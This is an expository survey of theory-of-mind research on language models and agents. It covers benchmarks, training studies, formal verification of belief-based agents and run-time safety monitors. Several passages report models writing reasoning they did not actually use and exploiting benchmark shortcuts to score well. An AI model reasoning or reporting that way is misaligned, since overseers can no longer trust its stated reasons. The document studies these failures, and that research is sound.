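A model may describe someone's belief correctly and still fail to use it, even to predict what that person will do next. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and whether paying was reasonable.

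The table shows the percentage of correct answers; guessing would score 50%. For the columns marked "reminded", the prompt included the model's own earlier answer about what the person knew.

| Model | What she knows | What she will do | Reminded | Whether it was reasonable | Reminded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 82.8 | 15.3 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 89.5 | 10.0 | 25.8 |
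| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 96.9 | 24.9 | 84.1 |

Scores as low as 10% can't come from guessing. The models were judging Mary as if she knew about the mould, even though they had just answered that she didn't. GPT-5, released in 2025, showed the same pattern, scoring 98.5% on knowledge, 64.4% on behaviour and 40.0% on judgement.

Asking the three models in the table to think step by step improved their predictions of behaviour much less than the reminder did. For judgement, it helped Llama more than the reminder did and helped GPT-4o almost as much as the reminder did, but all three still scored below 40%. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned at length that the neighbour would keep away because of the snake, but never considered whether the neighbour could know about it. A kitchen agent could likewise write a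 page about the full pot without mentioning what its partner had seen.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three possible explanations for such gaps. The model may lack the ability, have it but use it only when prompted, or represent the belief without connecting it to its choice of action. The effect of the reminders supports the second explanation for predicting behaviour. The reminders worked less well for judgement, where GPT-4o and Llama remained below chance.

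*EnactToM* tests agents that have to act in a shared simulated house, where each can enter only certain rooms and send only a few messages. One agent may know which cabinet an object belongs in, while only another can reach that cabinet. Every task can be solved if the agents know one another's private information. At the end, the agents also answer questions about what the others know.

The benchmark's headline comparison, 45.0% on belief questions against 0.0% on reliable completion of hard tasks, exaggerates the gap. The first figure is an average over single attempts, while the second counts only tasks that a model completed in all three attempts. Averaged over single attempts, the seven models completed about 5% of the hard tasks. The gap is still large, but part of it comes from how the tasks were made. Of the examples given to the generator of the hard set, 90% were tasks that current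 models had failed to complete, which favours tasks that are hard to carry out over ones with hard belief questions. On the standard set, Gemini-Flash completed 42.5% of tasks but answered only 27.5% of belief questions correctly, and Gemini-Pro showed a similar reversal.

Of 40 failed attempts checked by hand, 37 involved poor handling of who knew what. In one, an agent told its partners which cabinet was right only after they had used up their messages and put the object in the wrong one. A correct belief about what the partners didn't know would have helped only if the agent had acted on it sooner.

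### Can training produce a general ability?

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions from three theory-of-mind benchmarks. Its accuracy on FANToM, which uses conversations, rose from 27.0% to 91.5% after training on that benchmark. On OpenToM, which was not used in training, every trained version scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model.

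Sarangi and Salam trained a model on Hi-ToM questions with up to three levels of nested belief, then tested it on questions with four, such as what A thinks B thinks C thinks D thinks. It scored 94.2% on the four-level questions but only 73.3% on the simplest ones. A model that was working through the beliefs should do worse on longer chains. The researchers concluded that the model was exploiting patterns in the way the stories were written.

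*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) found such a pattern in Hi-ToM, where the right answer is usually the object's location when the outermost person in the question left the scene. Following this rule gives the correct answer to 95% of the questions, and 99% of those with three or four levels, without considering anyone else's beliefs. The audit found shortcuts in four of eight popular benchmarks, including all three that Sarangi and Salam had used for training. Questions about beliefs were more vulnerable than questions about intentions, because tracking objects is often enough to answer belief questions.

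Zhong and colleagues then trained the same model on benchmarks that passed the audit. The table shows its accuracy on OpenToM after training on that benchmark.

| Training | All questions | Second-order questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 45.7% |
| Supervised, answers only | 83.1% | 77.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, answers only | 78.7% | 79.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with written reasoning | 89.1% | 87.7% |

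They also report that reinforcement learning with written reasoning generalised better than supervised training to unfamiliar settings and deeper questions. This is good evidence that the earlier failure came largely from the training data, not from the size of the model or the use of reinforcement learning. It doesn't show that the model would act on what it had learned, because the tests are still questions about stories.

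*Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the step from belief to action. Its models write a short if-then rule before answering, for example that if a barista thinks her jug holds oat milk, she will make the latte with it. Across five Qwen models and four benchmarks, reinforcement learning with these rules averaged 74.2% accuracy, compared with 67.0% for free-form reasoning, and used about half as much text. Supervised training to imitate rules written by a stronger model did worse than supervised training on the answers alone.

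The rules may have done little for the step they were meant to improve. The gains were largest and most consistent on Hi-ToM and ToMi, both of which Zhong and colleagues had flagged as open to shortcuts. On BigToM, the only one of the four benchmarks that tests how beliefs lead to actions, the smallest model gained 12.1 points. The two largest gained 0.3 and 1.1 points, but they already scored above 92% and had little room to improve.

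### Does the written belief drive the action?

Like a labelled variable, a written belief explains an action only if the action depends on it. Stated reasoning can fail this test. Gu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chen and others in which the reasoning that models wrote down did not always match the reasoning they used. Zhong and colleagues found that models trained on shortcut-prone data reached about 94% accuracy, but their written reasoning was logically unsound 90% of the time, so the correct answers usually did not come from it.

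Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their reward checks only the output's format and whether the answer is right, so a model could earn full reward while writing a rule it didn't use. They also gave the rules to another model, GPT-4o-mini. Rules from the larger Qwen models mostly improved its answers, but rules from the two smallest made them worse, even though writing rules had raised those two models' own average accuracy. Perhaps the text meant something to the small models beyond its literal content, or perhaps they benefited from the format and ignored the content.

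Notes that an agent keeps for its own later use might be more closely tied to its behaviour. *Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, 2026) had three Claude agents play 100 hands of poker against one another. In half of the conditions, the agents could write notes and reread them between hands. Without being told to model their opponents, they wrote remarks such as "Doyle folds to aggression on the turn", and one agent then bluffed Doyle into folding. Agents without notes showed no sign of modelling opponents. That contrast is partly built into the experiment, because Lin and Hou judged opponent modelling from the notes and had told the other agents not to write any.

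There is some evidence that the notes affected play. Agents with notes followed a standard cautious strategy in 67% of their opening decisions, compared with 79% for agents without them. After an agent first described an opponent in its notes, its play against that opponent changed about twice as much as play changed at arbitrary points in games without notes. However, a further significance test of this change found no clear effect (p = 0.26), and an agent that has just noticed something about an opponent might change its play whether or not it writes the observation down. Only 55.4% of the descriptions were right about the direction in which the opponent differed from the others, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance, although stronger descriptions tended to concern more unusual opponents.

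The direct way to test whether an agent acts on a belief it has written is to change the text and leave everything else alone. Lin and Hou could have replaced "Doyle folds" with "Doyle never folds" and checked whether the bluffs stopped. In the kitchen, an engineer could pause the agent after it writes "my partner thinks the pot is empty", change the sentence to "my partner knows the pot is full", and resume. If the agent acts on the sentence, it should switch from fetching a plate to fetching an onion. The reminders in *SimpleToM* are a weaker version of this test, because they add a belief instead of reversing one and also hint that the belief is relevant.

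An agent may ignore the edited sentence without having hidden its real reasons, because it can still read in the record that the partner was in the far corner when the last onion went in. It may sensibly trust the record over a sentence that contradicts it. An engineer would learn more from episodes in which the record doesn't settle what the partner believes, so that either sentence could be true. *Agentic Large Language Models* proposes changing the belief inside the network while the model plays a game such as Hanabi, without being asked about beliefs. Sobotka and colleagues steered language models' internal beliefs in simpler games and found a weak effect on the models' final choices.

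## Proving properties of agents that represent others

Editing an agent's belief and watching its next move leaves some doubt about how it will behave, even after many tests. If a cook completes 3,000 test episodes without bumping into its partner, its true collision rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000 episodes at the 95% confidence level, and it could be higher in kitchens unlike those tested. Formal verification aims instead to prove that no collision can happen, within stated limits on the starting positions and the partner's actions.

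Before a program can check a property, the property must be written in a formal language. This is usually temporal logic, which adds operators such as □ ("always") and ◊ ("eventually") to ordinary logic. Let P mean that the partner is in a certain corridor, and E that the agent enters it. Then □(P → ¬E) means the agent never enters while the partner is there. If B means "the agent believes", then □(B P → ¬E) means the agent never enters while it *believes* the partner is there. To check the second property, the program must look up whether B P is true at each moment, so the agent needs a variable for the belief.

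### Checking programs that contain beliefs

Belief-desire-intention programs suit this kind of proof because programmers write out every belief, goal and plan. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes AJPF, a model checker for programs written in Gwendolen, a belief-desire-intention language. A model checker explores every possible run of a system and looks for one that breaks the property. AJPF checks the code that the agent will actually run, and the properties can include statements such as "the agent believes it has reached the goal".

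Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, used AJPF on vehicles that follow a human-driven leader in a close convoy. To join, a vehicle sends a request to the leader, which tells another vehicle to open a gap and then sends its agreement. They proved that a joining vehicle never starts changing lanes unless it believes the leader has agreed.

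This took around 12 hours for a single vehicle's program. AJPF treats each incoming message or perception as a belief that may or may not arrive, and tries every combination. With five yes-or-no beliefs that can change at every step, there are 32 combinations at each step and 32,768 sequences over three steps. Two more beliefs raise the number of sequences to about two million, although a checker can merge those that lead to the same state. When Kamali and colleagues considered adding two procedures for communication delays, the program became so large that AJPF could not verify any property.

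To check the whole platoon, they therefore replaced each agent with a simpler model that kept its messages and timing but left out its beliefs, and gave the result to Uppaal, a model checker for timed systems. Uppaal checked a leader and three vehicles in under three seconds. It confirmed, for instance, that a vehicle receives the leader's agreement only after another vehicle has made room. A later paper, *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (2018), reused the agent program with minor changes and did not have to repeat the earlier proofs.

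The two checks complement each other. AJPF connects the belief "the leader has agreed" to the lane change, and Uppaal connects the leader's agreement to an actual gap in the traffic. But this belief only records a message. The vehicles hold no beliefs about what the leader believes, and the method checks each agent's beliefs separately. As Kamali and colleagues say, the guarantee also depends on their simplified model of the environment being correct.

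### Networks that label another agent's intention

In most learned agents, beliefs come from a neural network. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) describes work from 2020 in which Akintunde, Lomuscio and others checked what agents can bring about together over time when they perceive through a network and choose actions by written rules. The 2025 paper's own method is for networks that feed a probabilistic logical reasoner, and it checks whether the reasoner's conclusion still holds after small changes to the input.

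*Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) analyses a case in which a neural network labels another agent's intention. A car approaches a pedestrian at a crossing. The network receives the pedestrian's last two positions and outputs "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely" to cross. The car observes this label and its own speed, which takes one of 11 values from 0 to 30 km/h, and can accelerate, brake or do neither. The pedestrian can step out or turn back at any moment.

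The network's activation function allows the space of positions to be divided into finitely many flat-sided regions, each with the same label throughout. The program can then reason about regions instead of infinitely many positions. Yan and colleagues also assume that the pedestrian sees everything, including what the car perceives. This is a worst case for safety, and it removes the need for nested beliefs because the pedestrian can work out the car's beliefs exactly.

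The method searches for a safe strategy for the car rather than checking an already trained one. It found a safe strategy in many cases, but from one starting point the network recognised the pedestrian's intention late, and the researchers could not find a strategy that was always safe. The analysis is useful because it includes the trained network and its mistakes. However, it starts from the pedestrian's coordinates, so it does not cover errors in getting them from a camera.

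The computation is slow even at this size. Every reported run of the crossing game reached the two-hour limit before the upper and lower bounds on the car's expected reward met. In a second game, a pursuer with a 14-neuron perception network chases an evader. The program bounded the pursuer's expected reward between 5.07 and 9.18 after 15 minutes, and between 5.28 and 6.63 after two hours. Unfinished runs are still useful because the bounds are valid whenever the program stops.

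### What the proof leaves out

Suppose an engineer has proved the corridor property □(B P → ¬E) for an agent whose belief comes from a network, and the network misses the partner in 2% of the cases in which the partner is there. In 1,000 such cases, the network detects the partner 980 times, and the proof guarantees that the agent stays out. In the other 20, the agent doesn't believe that the partner is there, so the property holds even if the agent enters. The agent may still stay out for some other reason, so it enters in at most 2% of these cases. The proof covers the step from belief to action but not the network's step from observation to belief.

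If misses are independent, an agent with a 2% miss rate that comes to an occupied corridor 50 times has a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64% chance of missing the partner at least once. The 2% is also an estimate. Twenty misses in 1,000 trials are compatible with a true rate from about 1.3% to 3.1%, and the rate may be different in a building with worse lighting.

One way to narrow the gap is to include the error rates in the proof. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) divides operation into scenarios, such as different lighting conditions, and bounds the probability of an error over any sequence of them. In a simplified version of the corridor, the network might miss the partner 1% of the time in good light and 6% in dim light. Over 30 encounters in good light and 10 in dim light, the probability of at least one miss is 1 − 0.99³⁰ × 0.94¹⁰, or about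 60%. The method assumes that the error rates depend only on the current conditions and state, which would be false if, for example, the partner had started wearing a coat the same colour as the wall.

Another way is to account for the network's uncertainty. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) criticises some earlier work for giving no formal guarantee that connects perception errors to safety, and points to conformal methods. These make a network output a set of possible answers that contains the true one with at least a chosen probability. The agent would enter the corridor only if "empty" were the only answer in the set. At 99% coverage, the set would omit the true answer in at most 1% of all cases, but the agent would spend more time waiting outside empty corridors.

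But the basic conformal guarantee is an average over all cases. If the partner is in the corridor only 10% of the time, all the errors could fall in that 10%, and the agent could miss the partner one time in ten when the corridor is occupied while still meeting the 99% target. An engineer would have to set the coverage separately for occupied corridors. The same applies to false beliefs, which are also rare. Doering and colleagues' pedestrian model recognised them so poorly that a proof based on its belief labels would guarantee very little about how an agent treats a mistaken partner.

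### Proofs without a belief variable

Someone who prefers end-to-end training can reasonably reply that people want the agent to stay out of the corridor when the partner is there, and that this property, □(P → ¬E), doesn't mention a belief. If an engineer can prove it for the whole network, the proof covers perception and decision together, including the remaining 2%.

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, prove properties of agents that use recurrent networks. Their program starts from a range of initial states and finds which states the environment and the agents' memories could reach at each later step. It first computes wide bounds on the reachable values, which is quick, and uses a slower exact method if those bounds are too wide to decide whether the property holds.

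In an environment where a cart has to keep a pole upright, the researchers proved that a policy with two recurrent layers of 16 units keeps it balanced forever. They found a set of states that includes every starting state, in which the pole is always upright, and which the system can never leave. For a larger policy that lands a spacecraft in wind, they checked whether the spacecraft's tilt stays within a limit at a single step, up to ten steps ahead. At step ten this took between 396 and 553 seconds, depending on the limit, compared with 1,392 to 2,241 seconds for the best earlier method.

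They also verified teams of two and four agents in Simple Spread, where the agents have to cover a set of landmarks without colliding. They checked whether the first agent reaches a landmark and stays there. Each policy had two recurrent layers of eight units, and computing time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps, which was at most nine. By comparison, Mon-Williams and colleagues' recurrent cook had a hidden state of 128 numbers and played for hundreds of steps. For properties with no time limit, Hosseini and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide every case.

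A proof can also start from an image, as in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025), which calculates limits on how each pixel changes as objects in the scene move and carries those limits through the controller. The method works on CartPole, Pendulum and Acrobot, which are standard control tasks whose very simple images follow an exact formula. Images of a real corridor don't, so part of the 2% would return as the difference between modelled and real images.

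The reply also applies to some properties about a partner's belief, because these can be rewritten as properties of what the partner has seen.

| Property | Can an engineer state it without a belief variable in the agent? |
|---|---|
| The two cooks never collide | Yes, from their positions |
| If the partner has not looked into the pot since before the last onion went in, the agent fetches a plate | Yes, from the history of the simulation |
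| The agent never enters the corridor while it believes the partner is there | No |
| If the agent is unsure what the partner believes, it waits | No |
| The agent never knowingly blocks the partner | No |

The property in the second row restates the false-belief kitchen example without using the word "belief". This works because a simulator records what the partner has seen, and because this partner learns about the pot only by looking. If somebody can tell the partner about the onion, the engineer has to add that to the property. With a human partner, there may be no complete list of such exceptions.

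The last three rows concern the agent's beliefs, which matter when perfect behaviour is impossible. No agent can guarantee that it will never block a partner it can't see, so a proof of the unconditional property would fail, and the engineer couldn't tell from the failure whether the decision rule was at fault. Kamali and colleagues aimed for the weaker guarantee that a vehicle never *deliberately* chooses an unsafe state. This requirement is reasonable for any agent with limited sensors, and it can't be expressed without referring to the agent's beliefs.

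Hosseini and colleagues remark that their logic could easily include the agents' hidden states, although they had no interest in reasoning about them. The basic statements in their logic are linear inequalities, and comparing a linear probe's output with a threshold is also a linear inequality. As a compromise, an engineer could train a probe for "the partner thinks the pot is empty" on a recurrent cook, and try to prove that the cook fetches a plate whenever the probe's output is above a threshold. The proof would be sound, but its value would depend entirely on the probe. It would have the same gap between observation and belief as a labelled layer, and it would not establish that the cook acts *because* of what the probe detects, which would still require an intervention.

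### Checking beliefs at run time

When an agent is too large to verify, an engineer can add a monitor, a small program that checks the agent's behavior as it runs and intervenes if the agent is about to break a rule. The monitor only has to handle situations that actually occur, and it may be simple enough to verify.

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, built one for a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear waste stores. Ordinary, unverified navigation software drives the robot. The monitor is a Gwendolen program with a single plan. If the laser scanner detects something within 5 cm, the monitor acquires the belief "too close", sends a stop command and adds the belief "stopped". With AJPF, the researchers proved

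□( B too_close → ◊ B stopped ).

This is weaker than the original requirement, which was to stop immediately. AJPF can't express time limits, so the proof allows any delay. Since the plan adds the belief "stopped" after sending the command, the property could also hold on a robot whose brakes had failed. The researchers dealt with part of this separately by proving, for a model of the program that passes commands to the wheels, that a stop request replaces every other command with zero speed. In laboratory tests with obstacles moved in front of it as it drove, the robot stopped every time it detected one within the threshold. The researchers also point out that stopping is not always safe, for example next to a hazard.

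In the corridor, a monitor that reads the agent's own belief variable would block any decision that contradicts the belief. This is useful if the policy is a large network that might ignore its labels. It wouldn't help in the 2% of cases in which the belief is wrong, because the monitor would rely on the same wrong belief. For those cases, the monitor needs its own source of information. If a second detector misses the partner 5% of the time, and its misses are independent of the first one's, both fail in only 0.1% of cases, but detectors that share a sensor tend to fail together. In the *Safe-ROS* prototype, the monitor and the navigation software used the same laser scanner and computer, and Benjumea and colleagues say that a final version should separate them.

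A monitor also needs readable input. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) explains that rules are hard to write for systems that work on learned representations, because these systems often lack simple variables describing the state. Each new concept in a rule, such as a gripper "dropping" an object, may need a new perception module. The paper proposes a different way to write rules for such systems. An engineer who already has a labelled belief layer avoids much of this difficulty, at least for the beliefs that layer labels.

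A monitor can also check the beliefs that language-model agents state in sentences. In *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the system translates an agent's written beliefs into logical facts and rules, and a solver checks them for contradictions. If it finds any, the agent gets an explanation and can revise its beliefs before resubmitting its response. This would catch a cook that wrote both "my partner has not seen the pot since it was empty" and "my partner knows the pot is full", but not one whose beliefs were consistent but false, or one that wrote sensible beliefs and then ignored them.

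### Why one driving company keeps labelled objects

Self-driving cars face the corridor problem at every junction, and companies disagree about whether to keep labelled variables. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a compromise. The company trains its model end to end, and the parts of the model exchange learned embeddings, but the model also outputs compact structured descriptions of objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. Waymo says it keeps these descriptions because they make it possible to check the car's decisions for correctness and safety while it drives, run realistic simulations efficiently, and give the model verifiable feedback in training.

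The model also predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path for the car. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate onboard layer then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if the path breaks one or risks a collision. Waymo calls this arrangement non-negotiable because it is hard to understand how the network in a purely end-to-end system makes its decisions.

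This resembles a policy with labelled variables and a large residual. The checking layer is also learned, so it provides a run-time check, not a formal proof. The structured outputs Waymo lists mostly describe the physical world and include no variable for what another driver has seen or believes, so nobody could use them to state a rule like "if the cyclist has not noticed the car, slow down".

Waymo's evidence is its safety record. In 2025 it reported less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. The structured outputs can't take all the credit, because the cars also rely on lidar, radar and detailed maps. In an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs the company's onboard software, said that purely end-to-end systems had not met its safety bar at the scale at which it operates. Tesla, Wayve and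 Waabi are relying on end-to-end networks. Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo, and considers the question open. Comparing the same car with and without the structured outputs would give much stronger evidence, but Waymo's two accounts don't include such a comparison.
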